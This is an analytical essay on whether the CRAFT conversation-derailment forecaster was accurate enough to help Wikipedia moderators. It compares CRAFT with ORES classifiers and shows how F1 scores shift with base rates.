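# Is an imperfect classifier good enough to help human moderators? The argument from comparable tools and its limits

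## Background: forecasting hostile conversations and scoring the forecasts

An online conversation derails when it starts out civil and turns into a personal attack or other hostility that breaks the community's rules. A forecasting model is a classifier that estimates, after each new comment, the chance that the conversation will derail. *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task, using discussions among Wikipedia editors, and much of the later work comes from the same group at Cornell University. The forecasts are meant to warn moderators while people are still being polite, when moderators have more options than they do after someone has lost their temper.

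Forecasts of whether a conversation will turn hostile are often wrong. In *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions*, Schluger, Chang and colleagues (2022) still gave Wikipedia moderators a prototype that included one forecasting model, CRAFT, reasoning that it scored about as well as some models Wikipedia already used. Judging that reasoning requires knowing what the moderators do, what CRAFT computes, and what its published scores measure.

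### Moderators and talk pages

Most moderation is reactive. A moderator finds an insulting comment or receives a report of it, then removes it or suspends its author, but by then people have read it. Pre-screening avoids this by holding each comment until a moderator approves it. The New York Times pre-screens its comments, but this takes so much work that in 2022, as Schluger and colleagues noted, the newspaper accepted comments only on top stories and only for eight hours on weekdays, even with software helping.

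Proactive moderation means watching or stepping into a conversation before anyone has broken a rule. In a broad sense it includes posted rules and page design, but the kind that requires forecasts is a person monitoring a tense exchange. Wikipedia's guidelines allow formal sanctions, such as blocking an editor, only after an actual offence, so an early intervention is just a comment, such as a reminder about civility or an attempt to bring the argument back to the article. A mistaken forecast therefore does fairly little harm to the editors concerned, though probably some, because one administrator told Schluger and colleagues that editors tend to take an administrator's arrival as a sign that a sanction is coming.

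The discussions take place on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue over what articles should contain. The moderators are volunteer administrators who choose to spend part of their time on these discussions. Wikipedia's community elects administrators, who can delete articles and block users. Those who moderate discussions have no separate title, and they largely decide for themselves when a remark is an attack worth removing.

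Moderators cannot read every conversation. When Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the talk-page history of English Wikipedia, they got roughly 50 million conversations on 16 million pages. Most of those are over, but there are still too many active ones to read. One of the nine administrators whom Schluger and colleagues interviewed knew of 60 or 65 ongoing discussions that were "always going to be at risk", and mostly came across trouble by chance or because somebody asked for help. Administrators also had difficulty following the discussions they did find. Another described leaving a heated page and not noticing when it escalated ("The hand grenade has gone off and I didn't even hear it"), and a third complained that Wikipedia's software, as of 2022, offered no easy way to get updates on a single discussion.

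Most of the comments a moderator would read when looking for trouble are harmless. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that about one percent of Wikipedia comments are antisocial. A list of live conversations with the riskiest at the top would save moderators a good deal of searching, if the ranking were reasonably accurate.

### How CRAFT produces a risk score

*Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) introduced CRAFT (Conversational Recurrent Architecture for Forecasting) to deal with two difficulties. The first is that tension often shows only in how comments relate to each other. In the paper's opening example, two editors argue about the dates of a Belgian political crisis. No single comment is offensive, but one editor keeps asking for sources and the other keeps dismissing the question. A human reader can sense where the conversation is heading. The second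 difficulty is that nobody knows in advance how long a conversation will run or when an attack might come. Earlier systems mostly used a fixed window, often just the first comment and its reply, which in the Belgian example ends before the pattern appears.

CRAFT is a recurrent neural network, a design that works through a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates at each step. It has two such networks stacked on each other. The lower one goes through a comment word by word, and its final state serves as a numerical encoding of that comment. The upper one goes through the comment encodings in order, so that its state after the nth comment encodes the text of the conversation so far and the sequence of its comments, though not who wrote them. A small three-layer network then converts that state into the risk score, a number between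 0 and 1. Written out for a conversation with comments c₁ to cₙ:

CRAFT(c₁, …, cₙ) = P(cₙ₊₁ is an attack)

When the next comment arrives, the upper network takes one more step and a new score comes out.

Training such a network takes far more data than a few thousand labelled conversations, so Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil trained it in two stages. They first trained it to generate replies, like a chatbot, using a million unlabelled Wikipedia conversations. This gave the encoders a usable representation of how discussions go. Then they attached the prediction layers and trained the whole network on the labelled conversations. They gave it every comment before the attack, with a target of 1, or every comment except the last if the conversation stayed calm, with a target of 0. When they skipped the first stage, the model did no better than guessing.

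Half of those labelled conversations ended in an attack, but attacks are much rarer on live talk pages. It is therefore safer to use the risk scores to rank conversations than to read a score of 0.6 as a 60 percent chance of an attack.

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil tested whether CRAFT uses the order of comments. They took conversations it had flagged and shuffled the comments before the one that set off the alert. In roughly a fifth of cases, the alert went away. They also repeated the training and testing with all comments shuffled, and accuracy fell from 66.5 to 65 percent on Wikipedia and from 63.4 to 59.5 percent on Reddit. So CRAFT does use order, though on Wikipedia order accounts for only a point or two of its accuracy.

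The system raises an alert when the risk score exceeds a threshold, which Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil chose on a separate portion of the data. If the score exceeds the threshold after any comment, the whole conversation counts as forecast to derail, even if the score later falls. Otherwise, the conversation counts as forecast to stay civil. When Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues restated the task six years later in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025), they kept this rule for their headline scores.

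Under this rule, a discussion that heats up, triggers an alert and then cools down counts as a false alarm, even if the tension was real and a moderator would have wanted to know about it. Each further comment also gives the score another chance to cross the threshold. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) addresses this problem by holding back an alert when simulated continuations of the conversation suggest that it could recover.

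CRAFT was the best forecasting model of 2019. Tran and colleagues found that larger language models have since outperformed it, but the 2022 prototype used CRAFT, and the argument for that prototype relies on CRAFT's published scores.

### The test conversations

The Wikipedia data began with the 1,270 conversations that Zhang and colleagues assembled in 2018. Finding attacks by reading at random would have taken too long, so they first ran an automatic toxicity classifier over the talk pages to pick out candidates. Three paid annotators then read each candidate that seemed to turn nasty, and the researchers kept only the 14 percent or so in which all three saw a personal attack at the end. A second round of annotation removed conversations that were already rude before the attack. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil used the same procedure to extend the collection to 4,188 conversations, focusing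 on longer ones with at least four comments before the attack and capping the length at ten.

Half of the 4,188 conversations end in an attack. Each of these is paired with a conversation of similar length from the same talk page that stayed civil throughout. The pairing is meant to stop a model from scoring well by recognising topics. Arguments about politics end in attacks more often than arguments about most other things, so without the pairing a model could learn to flag politics.

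The second collection comes from ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to talk them out of it. A conversation counts as derailed if a moderator eventually removed a comment in it under the forum's rule against rudeness and hostility. The collection has 6,842 conversations, again half derailed and half not, and both conversations in each pair come from replies to the same post. These labels are closer to what moderators act on, but they are messier because some conversations contain earlier hostile comments that no moderator removed.

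Both collections yield a balanced test set. The base rate, or the share of cases in which the event occurs, is fixed at 50 percent regardless of how often the event happens in practice. It is hard to say in general how much this makes a model look better than it is. The pairing makes the test harder than live use because it removes topic as a clue. But requiring all three annotators to agree removes borderline attacks, which are presumably the hardest for both models and people.

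### The 2019 results as a confusion table

The researchers used 60 percent of each collection for training, 20 percent for choosing settings such as the threshold, and the last 20 percent for the test, with paired conversations kept together. For Wikipedia that makes a test set of about 840 conversations. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil published rates and no raw counts, but with 420 conversations on each side the counts follow from the rates almost exactly:

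| | Ended in an attack | Stayed civil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 324 | 185 | 509 |
| No alert | 96 | 235 | 331 |
| Total | 420 | 420 | 840 |

Accuracy is the share of all conversations that the model got right. Here that is 324 plus 235 out of 840, or 66.5 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from flipping a coin.

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. CRAFT raised 509 alerts, and 324 of them came before a real attack, so its precision was 63.7 percent. Recall is the share of real cases that get an alert. CRAFT caught 324 of 420, or 77.1 percent, and missed the other 96. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that get an alert, 185 of 420, which Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil report as 44.1 percent. People often confuse this rate with the share of alerts that are false, which is 100 percent minus precision, or about 36 percent (185 of 509).

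The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) into their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

CRAFT's F1 score is 69.8 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is, so a model with very high recall and very low precision gets a low F1. The formula does not count the 235 calm conversations that CRAFT correctly left alone.

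Because of that omission, F1 has a high baseline on balanced data, which makes CRAFT's 69.8 less impressive than it may sound. A system that raised an alert on every conversation without looking at it would have 100 percent recall and 50 percent precision on a balanced test set, for an F1 of 66.7. F1 and accuracy are both legitimate measures, but CRAFT beats that system by about three points on F1 and by more than sixteen on accuracy.

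Two further measures are useful for thinking about moderators. The likelihood ratio is recall divided by the false positive rate, and it is the factor by which an alert multiplies the odds of the event. For CRAFT it is 77.1 / 44.1, or about 1.75. On the balanced test set, an alert therefore raises the odds of an attack from even to 1.75 to 1, which is equivalent to the 63.7 percent precision. The filter rate is the share of all cases that the tool does not flag for human review. For CRAFT it is 331 of 840, so a moderator who read only the flagged conversations would skip 39 percent of the total and miss 96 attacks.

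In the 2019 test of CRAFT, the 2018 method, which used politeness cues in the first comment and reply, reached an F1 of 58.4. A much cruder model that counted words in all the comments so far reached 66.8, but it flagged 58.1 percent of the calm conversations, and its F1 was almost the same as that of a system that flags everything. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil also tested CRAFT without its upper network, so that each score depended on the latest comment alone. Recall fell from 77.1 to 66.7 percent, but the false positive rate also fell, from 44.1 to 36.9 percent, and precision was slightly higher than in the full model. Some, but not all, of the full model's advantage at its chosen threshold therefore comes from raising more alerts, since it still had the best trade-off between precision and recall across the range of thresholds.

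The results were weaker on ChangeMyView. Recall was about the same (77.5 percent), but precision was 60.4 percent, accuracy 63.4 percent and F1 67.9, and slightly more than half of the calm conversations got an alert.

People are not very good at this either. Zhang and colleagues showed volunteers the first two comments of each conversation in 100 pairs and asked which conversation in each pair would end in an attack. The majority vote of three volunteers was right 72 percent of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with CRAFT's 66.5 percent, because choosing between two conversations is easier than judging one on its own. But it suggests that much of what determines whether a conversation ends in an attack is not yet visible in those first two comments.

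A forecast also has to come early enough to be useful. For the Wikipedia attacks that CRAFT caught, the first alert came three comments ahead on average. It came at least three hours before the attack in over half of these cases, and at least twelve hours before in 39 percent. The twelve-hour figure is probably more relevant for a volunteer who checks in once or twice a day. These times are measured from when the forecast first crossed the alert threshold, and they exclude the 96 attacks that CRAFT missed. A lower threshold would give earlier warnings but more false alarms.

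Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil acknowledged the main gap in their work. They wrote that derailment is rare in practice and that a tool in real use would need a stricter threshold than the one in their test. They left it to later work to determine whether the resulting loss of recall would be acceptable. They also asked what balance of precision, recall and false positives would help moderators rather than waste their time, and proposed trying a prototype with real moderators.

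### ORES

Schluger and colleagues compared CRAFT with models from ORES, the Objective Revision Evaluation Service. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers, introduced ORES in 2015. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence Aims to Make Wikipedia Friendlier and Better* (2015) described an early version that used examples labelled by editors to tell damaging edits from innocent mistakes. A program sends ORES the number of an edit and gets back a prediction with a probability. Halfaker and Geiger's *ORES* (2020) reports that by 2020 the service offered 110 classifiers for 44 languages. Some estimate whether an edit damages an article or whether the editor acted in good faith, while others grade the quality of a whole article or sort it by topic.

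Patrollers, the volunteers who check new edits for vandalism, get the scores through programs such as Huggle, which queues edits for review, and through filters on Wikipedia's feed of recent changes. Some bots undo edits whose scores are high enough. Researchers use the scores as data, and one developer used the article-quality model to build a tool that suggests what students could add to their drafts.

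Halfaker and Geiger counted about 290,000 Wikipedia edits a day across all language editions, 142,000 of them in English. Reviewing all 290,000 at ten a minute, which they call an aggressive pace, would take patrollers 483 hours a day. A model that safely sets aside 90 percent of edits would cut this to about 48 hours. Patrollers therefore care about both recall and filter rate, and ORES lets developers request a threshold based on both, such as the one with the highest filter rate that still catches at least 75 percent of damaging edits. Each tool's developer chooses the threshold, so the same ORES model can support both a cautious bot and a review queue that includes many more edits.

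The Wikimedia Foundation began retiring the original ORES infrastructure in late 2023 and moved some of the models to a newer system, Lift Wing, where they run without further training. In *Help migrate WikiLoop*, a request to one tool's maintainers, the Foundation also offered developers a newer family of models, Revert Risk, as a more precise replacement for the damage and good-faith classifiers.

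## The argument from comparable tools, step by step

Schluger and colleagues make their case for CRAFT in a single paragraph, where they explain which model runs the prototype. They needed some reason to think it was good enough to show to working administrators. CRAFT's scores alone could not supply one, because nobody had established how accurate a forecast must be before a moderator gains from it, so Schluger and colleagues turned to ORES. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

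1. Forecasting models are approaching human intuition about which conversations will derail, though they are still less accurate than people.
2. CRAFT, the best forecasting model of the time, has an F1 score of 69.8 percent.
3. Some of the models in ORES have F1 scores close to that.
4. Wikipedia's moderators already use ORES.
5. Models like CRAFT, though imperfect, are therefore "mature enough to be potentially useful to moderators".

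The argument's conclusion is modest, but it is a good enough reason to build a prototype and ask people about it. The prototype was a password-protected website that followed eight talk pages, and nine administrators tried it during interviews of about an hour. If CRAFT had turned out to be useless, the researchers would have lost some work and the administrators an hour each. Showing risk scores to every administrator would need a stronger case. Schluger and colleagues called for a longer study of how moderators would use such a tool and for an analysis of its errors. They also warned against deploying one without features that discourage misuse, such as profiling editors by their past scores.

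Step 5 follows from step 4 only with two premises that the paragraph doesn't state. The first is that the ORES models with similar scores help moderators. The second is that a model with a similar F1 score will be about as helpful in a different job. Both could be true, but neither follows from the scores.

### Which ORES models?

Schluger and colleagues do not say which ORES models they mean. A footnote cites the model-information page for English Wikipedia, which lists the models' test statistics in machine-readable form. The ORES documentation of April 2022 describes seven types of model, including those for damage, good faith, article quality and topic, one that predicts whether someone will eventually undo an edit, and one that identifies new pages that need quick deletion.

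Even for a single model, the page gives several F1 scores, and "the model's F1 score" could mean any of them. Wikimedia's *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"* (2017), a post by ORES's lead developer Aaron Halfaker, explains the format. The page lists an F1 score for each label the model can assign, a plain average over the labels (the macro average), and an average that gives common labels more weight (the micro average). Halfaker's example is a model that sorts pages into acceptable, spam, vandalism and attack. Its F1 was 97 percent for acceptable pages and 14 percent for attacks, with a macro average of 51 percent and a micro average of 96 percent.

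Published figures exist for three of the candidates. In 2020, Halfaker and Geiger printed part of the page's entry for the English damage model, including the precision and recall needed to calculate its F1 scores. Wikimedia's *enwiki.draft_quality GradientBoosting model (with words_to_watch)* (2019) gives figures for a trial version of the new-page model. *Language-agnostic Topic Classification for Wikipedia* (Johnson, Gerlach and Sáez-Trumper, 2021) reports tests of the English topic model. CRAFT's averages in the last row come from its 2019 test results.

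| Model | F1 for the problem label | Macro average | Micro average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging edits | 42% | 70% | 95% |
| New pages | 16% (attack), 28% (vandalism), 53% (spam) | 49% | 97% |
| Article topics | does not apply | 78% | 85% |
| CRAFT | 70% | 66% | 66% |

The closest match to CRAFT's 69.8 percent is the macro average for damaging edits, at 69.7 percent. This may be a coincidence, since the page could have listed a newer version of the model by 2022. If Schluger and colleagues meant this figure, they were comparing different measures. The macro average gives equal weight to the model's scores for recognising damaging and harmless edits, and the score for harmless edits is 97 percent, largely because about 97 percent of edits are harmless. CRAFT's 69.8 percent measures only how well it recognises conversations that end in an attack. Its average over both labels is 66 percent,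 which is still fairly close to 69.7.

CRAFT's F1 on the problem label alone is 70 percent, against 42 percent for the damage model, but half of CRAFT's test conversations derailed, whereas only about 3 percent of edits do damage. At that lower rate, CRAFT's F1 would be about 11 percent. The ORES label closest in subject to CRAFT's is the one for attack pages, which are new articles written to disparage someone, and its F1 is only 16 percent. The topic model scores higher than CRAFT, but it sorts articles by subject and doesn't detect misconduct.

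A fairer comparison became possible a year after the prototype, when *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) tested the ORES damage models on edits from one week of July 2022, in all the languages that ORES covered. The models had to predict which edits other people would undo. On a balanced test set, ORES had an F1 of 65 percent and an accuracy of 71 percent. On its own balanced test set, CRAFT had an F1 of 69.8 percent and an accuracy of 66.5 percent. So step 3 is probably right in the loose sense that the two kinds of model score about equally well at their respective tasks when half of the cases are positive.

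### What the argument gets right

The argument from comparable tools is a good answer to the common objection that a tool like CRAFT is wrong about a third of the time. Wikipedia's moderators have long worked with models that make many mistakes. In Halfaker's 2017 post, the setting of the English damage model that caught 90 percent of damaging edits had a precision of only 13 percent and an F1 of 23 percent. Halfaker still offered it as a sensible setting for patrollers, since it left them with less than a quarter of the edits to review. If patrollers can work with a list in which seven out of eight alerts are false, a moderate F1 score does not rule a tool out.

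The same example counts against using F1 as the yardstick. The setting's recall and filter rate made it attractive, but its F1 was so low that a developer who insisted on an F1 near 70 percent would have rejected it.

Schluger and colleagues also argue that leaving moderation as it is harms moderators as well as readers, because moderators have to deal with hateful comments and sometimes with threats from the users they sanction. The administrators interviewed also found it hard to deal with experienced editors who write good articles but insult people. If they block such an editor, Wikipedia may lose a valuable author, but doing nothing may drive others away. One administrator described trying to rein in an influential editor as "an excruciating process". A friendly word before the editor insults anyone might spare administrators this choice.

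Schluger and colleagues conclude that "the status quo is not a neutral ethical choice". This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a forecasting tool to be free of risk before researchers may study it, but it is weaker support for CRAFT in particular. Reactive moderation can be harmful even if a given risk score does nothing to reduce that harm, and administrators can already step in early without a score. The useful comparison is between administrators who find tense discussions with CRAFT's help and those who find them by their present methods, which are mostly chance and requests for help.

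### What has to match for usefulness to carry over

If one tool helps its users, we have reason to expect another to help to the extent that the two are alike in the ways that matter. For alerts, at least five things matter: the metric, the mix of cases in the test, the event the model predicts, the action people take on an alert, and the consequences of each kind of error.

Both numbers that Schluger and colleagues compare are F1 scores, though they do not say which of ORES's F1 scores they mean. But two tools with similar F1 scores can perform very differently in use. Trokhymovych and colleagues tested a crude rule that flags every edit by an anonymous user and no others. On the balanced test set, this rule had an F1 of 72 percent, higher than either ORES or CRAFT. On edits in their natural proportions, with each system set to catch 75 percent of the bad ones, the rule had a precision of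 7 percent, no better than picking edits at random, while ORES had 22 percent. By the logic of steps 3 to 5, the rule would be at least as mature as ORES, yet no patroller would accept it. Trokhymovych and colleagues call metrics that depend on a threshold inadequate for comparing models, and prefer a measure of how well a model ranks bad edits above good ones.

The prototype also uses CRAFT for ranking. Administrators see a list of live conversations ordered by risk score, with arrows that show whether the latest comment raised or lowered each score. In the example from Schluger and colleagues, only six of the 78 ranked conversations score above 0.5. The display does not depend on the threshold at which CRAFT achieved its 69.8 percent. A moderator with time for ten conversations needs to know how many of the top ten will go wrong, which an F1 score from a balanced test set does not measure.

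Schluger and colleagues do not compare the mix of cases. Johnson and colleagues at Wikimedia declined to compare their scores with those of an earlier topic classifier because its test set was balanced and theirs had the natural, very uneven proportions. The mix can also vary widely within a single task. In the data that Trokhymovych and colleagues used for training, editors undid about 1 percent of edits on the Esperanto Wikipedia and 27 percent on the Hindi one.

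Even the same model can do worse when the cases change. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019) examined Wikipedia edits made through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The researchers judged a set of these edits by hand and applied ORES with its recommended thresholds. ORES missed many of the damaging edits and sent many harmless ones for review. If ORES's performance does not carry over to an unusual group of edits, it is weak evidence of how another model will do on talk pages. The prototype's pages were also unusual. Schluger and colleagues chose pages where they expected conflict, including the talk pages for Donald Trump, Kim Jong-un and global warming. Attacks are presumably more common on those pages than on most, so CRAFT's alerts would be correct more often there than across Wikipedia.

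ORES classifies edits that people have already made, so a patroller can open one and check the alert, whereas CRAFT predicts comments that nobody has written yet. Schluger and colleagues acknowledge near the end of their paper that predicting the future is inherently harder than detecting something that has happened, but they do not adjust the comparison. The difference also makes CRAFT's accuracy harder for moderators to judge. A patroller who checks fifty ORES alerts in an afternoon will have a fair idea of how often they are wrong, but an administrator who calms a discussion after a CRAFT alert will never find out whether it would have derailed.

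The two tools are most alike in what happens after an alert, because Schluger and colleagues deliberately copied the review queue of existing Wikipedia tools. In both cases the model ranks items and a person decides what to do. But ORES supports several kinds of action, each with its own standard. According to *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?*, developers should require a precision of at least 90 percent from a bot that acts without a human, and use the setting that catches 75 percent of damaging edits only for systems that send edits to people. For its newer Revert Risk model, Wikimedia sets the threshold separately for each wiki so that 15 percent of harmless edits get an alert. CRAFT's comparable rate in the 2019 test was 44 percent, and it could get down to 15 percent only by catching fewer attacks.

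A false alarm from CRAFT also takes more time and can do more harm than one from ORES. At the pace Halfaker and Geiger assume, a patroller spends about six seconds on a false alarm from ORES. With CRAFT, an administrator has to read a whole discussion and perhaps check on it for days. If the administrator steps in, the editors may feel accused. For Schluger and colleagues, the worst case is a moderator shutting down a civil conversation because of a wrong forecast, and they warn that people may speak less freely if this happens often. They accept that errors "can be more consequential in the proactive paradigm". This is a large concession, because it means CRAFT may need to be more accurate than ORES to be equally useful.

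A miss by CRAFT probably does less harm than a miss by ORES. When CRAFT misses a derailment, moderators handle the attack afterwards, as they do now, unless they trust the ranking and have stopped looking for trouble themselves. When ORES misses a damaging edit, the edit may stay in the article where readers can see it.

So the paper partly checks the metric and matches the form of the action by design. It acknowledges that the events and the consequences of errors differ, but doesn't work out how those differences affect the argument. It doesn't address the mix of cases.

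The same kind of argument can work much better when these things match. Johnson and colleagues wanted to replace ORES's topic models with a simpler one that works in almost any language. They reasoned that the new model was acceptable to deploy because it performed as well as one already in use. Both models assigned the same 64 topics and used labels from the same source, and a wrong topic does little harm. Johnson and colleagues still asked Wikipedia editors who knew the languages to check 3,200 of the new model's topic labels, and to do the same for the old models. On the English test data, the old model scored slightly higher, with a micro-averaged F1 of 85 percent against 84. But the editors judged 90 percent of the new model's English labels correct, against 86 percent of the old model's. Even for two models doing the same task, a small difference in F1 was a poor guide to which one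 people would find more accurate.

### In use, or shown to help?

Step 4 is that moderators use ORES, but the argument works only if ORES also helps them. Their use is evidence that it does, since patrollers are volunteers and can abandon a tool that wastes their time. But they may also keep using a mediocre tool because they have no alternative. Halfaker and Geiger found only three projects in Wikipedia's first fifteen years that had served live predictions for even one whole language edition. They calculated how many hours a good model could save patrollers, but did not check the estimate by comparing patrollers with and without ORES.

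It is also hard for editors to find out how well ORES works. In *ORES-Inspect*, Levonian, Halfaker and Terveen (2024) describe a website they built so that editors could audit the model that scores edits. They built it partly because gathering evidence about whether a model works is technically complex. One of ORES's creators was still working on ways for its users to check it nine years after it began.

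A tool can also help with one goal and damage another. Halfaker and Geiger review research on the vandalism-fighting tools that Wikipedians developed during the site's rapid growth between 2005 and 2007. These tools removed bad edits efficiently but replaced personal contact with template warnings, and the research links this to a steady fall in the number of editors. ORES came later, partly in response to such problems, but it has its own bias. Trokhymovych and colleagues found that it flagged anonymous editors' work at 20 times the rate for registered editors, although people undid anonymous edits at only about 8 times the rate for registered editors' edits. ORES flags influence which edits moderators undo, but this alone doesn't show that Wikipedia benefits. For talk pages, where the purpose is to keep people willing to work together, the number of problems found would be an especially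 incomplete measure of a tool's value.

### A precedent in medical devices

American law uses similar reasoning to let medical devices onto the market. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can usually avoid a full review of safety and effectiveness by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the manufacturer must show that it is as safe and effective as the older device and raises no different questions of safety. The older device may have been approved for sale by comparison with a still older one, and so on back to devices sold before 1976, when Congress created the first general system of review. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a committee of the Institute of Medicine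 objected that nobody had systematically assessed those early devices, so equivalence to them did not prove that a new device was safe or effective. The committee recommended replacing the process, but said it was not calling the devices on the market unsafe.

The FDA replied that it did not think the process should be eliminated, though it was open to improving it. The device industry's main trade association objected that the committee would give up a working system for one that it had not specified. Defenders could also point to decades of use in which serious recalls were rare relative to the number of devices cleared. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on the devices' record after they went on sale, and similarity alone would not support it. CRAFT's case is weaker on both similarity and record. Spotting a bad edit and forecasting an insult are different uses, so the comparison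 would probably fail the FDA's first requirement, and in 2022 forecasting tools had no comparable record of use by moderators. The committee's objection also applies to ORES, unless someone has shown that its models help.

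## What the same F1 score means when derailment is rare

CRAFT's F1 score of 69.8 percent comes from a balanced test set, while the 42 percent for ORES's English damage model comes from edits in roughly their natural proportions. F1 depends on the base rate, so the two scores are comparable only after they are converted to the same base rate, which takes simple algebra. CRAFT then looks much weaker next to ORES than it does on the original scores.

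### The base-rate formula

Suppose a model has recall r and false positive rate f, and the event happens in a share b of all cases. Out of N cases, bN are real, and the model raises an alert on rbN of them. The other (1 − b)N cases are harmless, and the model raises an alert on f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

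Putting this into the formula for F1 gives:

F1 = 2rb / (b(1 + r) + f(1 − b))

Recall is measured only on conversations that derail, and the false positive rate only on those that don't. Neither changes when the share of conversations that derail changes, as long as the conversations of each kind stay similar. Precision depends on both kinds, so it changes with that share, and so does F1.

F1 can vary widely with the base rate even when a model's error rates stay the same. Suppose that Revert Risk catches 75 percent of bad edits on every Wikipedia and wrongly flags 15 percent of good ones, the false positive rate that Wikimedia sets for it. At the Esperanto Wikipedia's base rate of about 1 percent, precision would be 5 percent and F1 would be 9 percent. At the Hindi Wikipedia's 27 percent, precision would be 65 percent and F1 would be 70 percent. Anyone who saw only the F1 scores would think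 that the model was good in Hindi and useless in Esperanto, although it would catch the same share of bad edits and wrongly flag the same share of good ones in both.

The same relation is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an alert is correct equal the odds of the event before the alert, b / (1 − b), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, r / f.

### The damage model and CRAFT at the same base rate

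Halfaker and Geiger print the test counts for the English damage model, which make the conversion possible:

| | Damaging edits | Good edits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 412 | 713 | 1,125 |
| No alert | 331 | 17,989 | 18,320 |
| Total | 743 | 18,702 | 19,445 |

The model caught 412 of 743 damaging edits, a recall of 55.5 percent, and flagged 713 of 18,702 good ones, a false positive rate of 3.8 percent. The base rate of damaging edits in the test data was also 3.8 percent.

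These counts give a precision of 36.6 percent, but the printed figure is 34 percent. With a base rate of 3.4 percent, the formula gives 34 percent and also matches the precision printed for another threshold of the same model. So ORES probably adjusts its statistics to an estimate of how common damage is among live edits. The discrepancy matters little here, because F1 is 42 percent with the printed precision and 44 percent with the raw counts.

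Neither Halfaker and Geiger nor Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil convert their results to other base rates, but the formula does it from the rates they published:

| Base rate | Damage model: precision | Damage model: F1 | CRAFT: precision | CRAFT: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 70% | 64% | 70% |
| 10% | 62% | 58% | 16% | 27% |
| 3.8% | 37% | 44% | 6.5% | 12% |
| 1% | 13% | 21% | 1.7% | 3.4% |

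On a balanced test set, the damage model would have an F1 of about 70 percent, the same as CRAFT. This estimate is reasonably close to the 65 percent that Trokhymovych and colleagues measured when they ran ORES on balanced data in many languages. The two models' scores match only at a base rate of 50 percent. At 3.8 percent, the damage model's F1 is more than three times CRAFT's, so the match could support the 2022 argument only for balanced data.

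The two models both score 70 percent but make errors in different proportions. CRAFT catches more of the real cases (77 percent against the damage model's 55) but also flags far more of the harmless ones (44 percent against 4). When half of all cases are real, the extra recall makes up for the false alarms. When real cases are rare, there are few to catch and many harmless ones to flag by mistake, so the false positive rate matters much more than recall. The likelihood ratios, which don't depend on the base rate, are about 14.5 for the damage model and 1.75 for CRAFT.

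Part of this gap comes from the choice of threshold, since the damage model's developers could have accepted more false alarms to get more recall. At one such setting, reported by Halfaker and Geiger, the model catches 75 percent of damaging edits, close to CRAFT's recall, and flags 8.7 percent of good ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8.6. At roughly equal recall, CRAFT flags about five times as large a share of the harmless cases.

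Moving the damage model to the looser setting also lowers its F1 from 42 to 35 percent on edits in their natural proportions, but would raise it from 70 to 82 percent on a balanced test set. A developer who tuned for F1 would therefore pick a different setting depending on the share of damaging edits in the test data.

If Schluger and colleagues meant the damage model's macro average, the comparison holds up no better, because CRAFT's macro average would drop from 66 to about 42 percent at a base rate of 3.8 percent. If they meant a different ORES model, the numbers above would change, but comparing the models would still require the same conversion.

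### A thousand conversations at a 1 percent base rate

Suppose a moderator's pages hold 1,000 conversations and 10 of them will derail. At its 2019 error rates, CRAFT would raise an alert on about 8 of the 10 and on about 437 of the 990 that stay civil, so fewer than one alert in fifty would be correct.

The alerts still have some value. A moderator who read conversations at random would go through 100 for each derailment found, while one who read only the flagged conversations would go through about 58. The alerts cut the number of conversations to read by more than half but miss two derailments. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The damage model saves patrollers much more reading. At the same base rate, it would flag about 43 edits in 1,000, five or six of them correctly.

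A balanced test does little to expose a model that raises too many alerts. *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025) reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-4o predicted derailment for 73.6 percent of conversations although only half derailed, and calls its high recall "artificially inflated" for that reason. Even if GPT-4o caught every derailment, it must also have flagged at least 47 percent of the calm conversations. At that rate, 990 calm conversations would produce at least 467 false alarms.

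Classifiers can do far better than CRAFT at a base rate this low when they detect attacks that have already happened. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) trained a model to recognise personal attacks in existing Wikipedia comments. On a random sample, its recall, precision and F1 score were all 63 percent, and its false positive rate was 0.34 percent. That F1 score is lower than CRAFT's, but the model's likelihood ratio is about 185, roughly a hundred times CRAFT's. Recognising an attack is much easier than predicting one, but someone who compared only the published F1 scores would conclude that CRAFT was more accurate.

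People would also struggle to predict rare derailments. Kim and colleagues had nine volunteers follow ChangeMyView conversations one comment at a time and raise an alert when they expected an attack. In the second round, the volunteers caught 55.6 percent of the derailments and gave false alarms on 15.6 percent of the civil conversations. Their likelihood ratio was about 3.6, twice CRAFT's on Wikipedia. The best of the newer models that Tran and colleagues tested reaches about 2.2 on ChangeMyView. At a base rate of 1 percent, only about 3.5 percent of the volunteers' alerts would be correct. Much of the difficulty comes from how rare derailment is, so a somewhat better model than CRAFT would not remove it.

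### How often conversations derail

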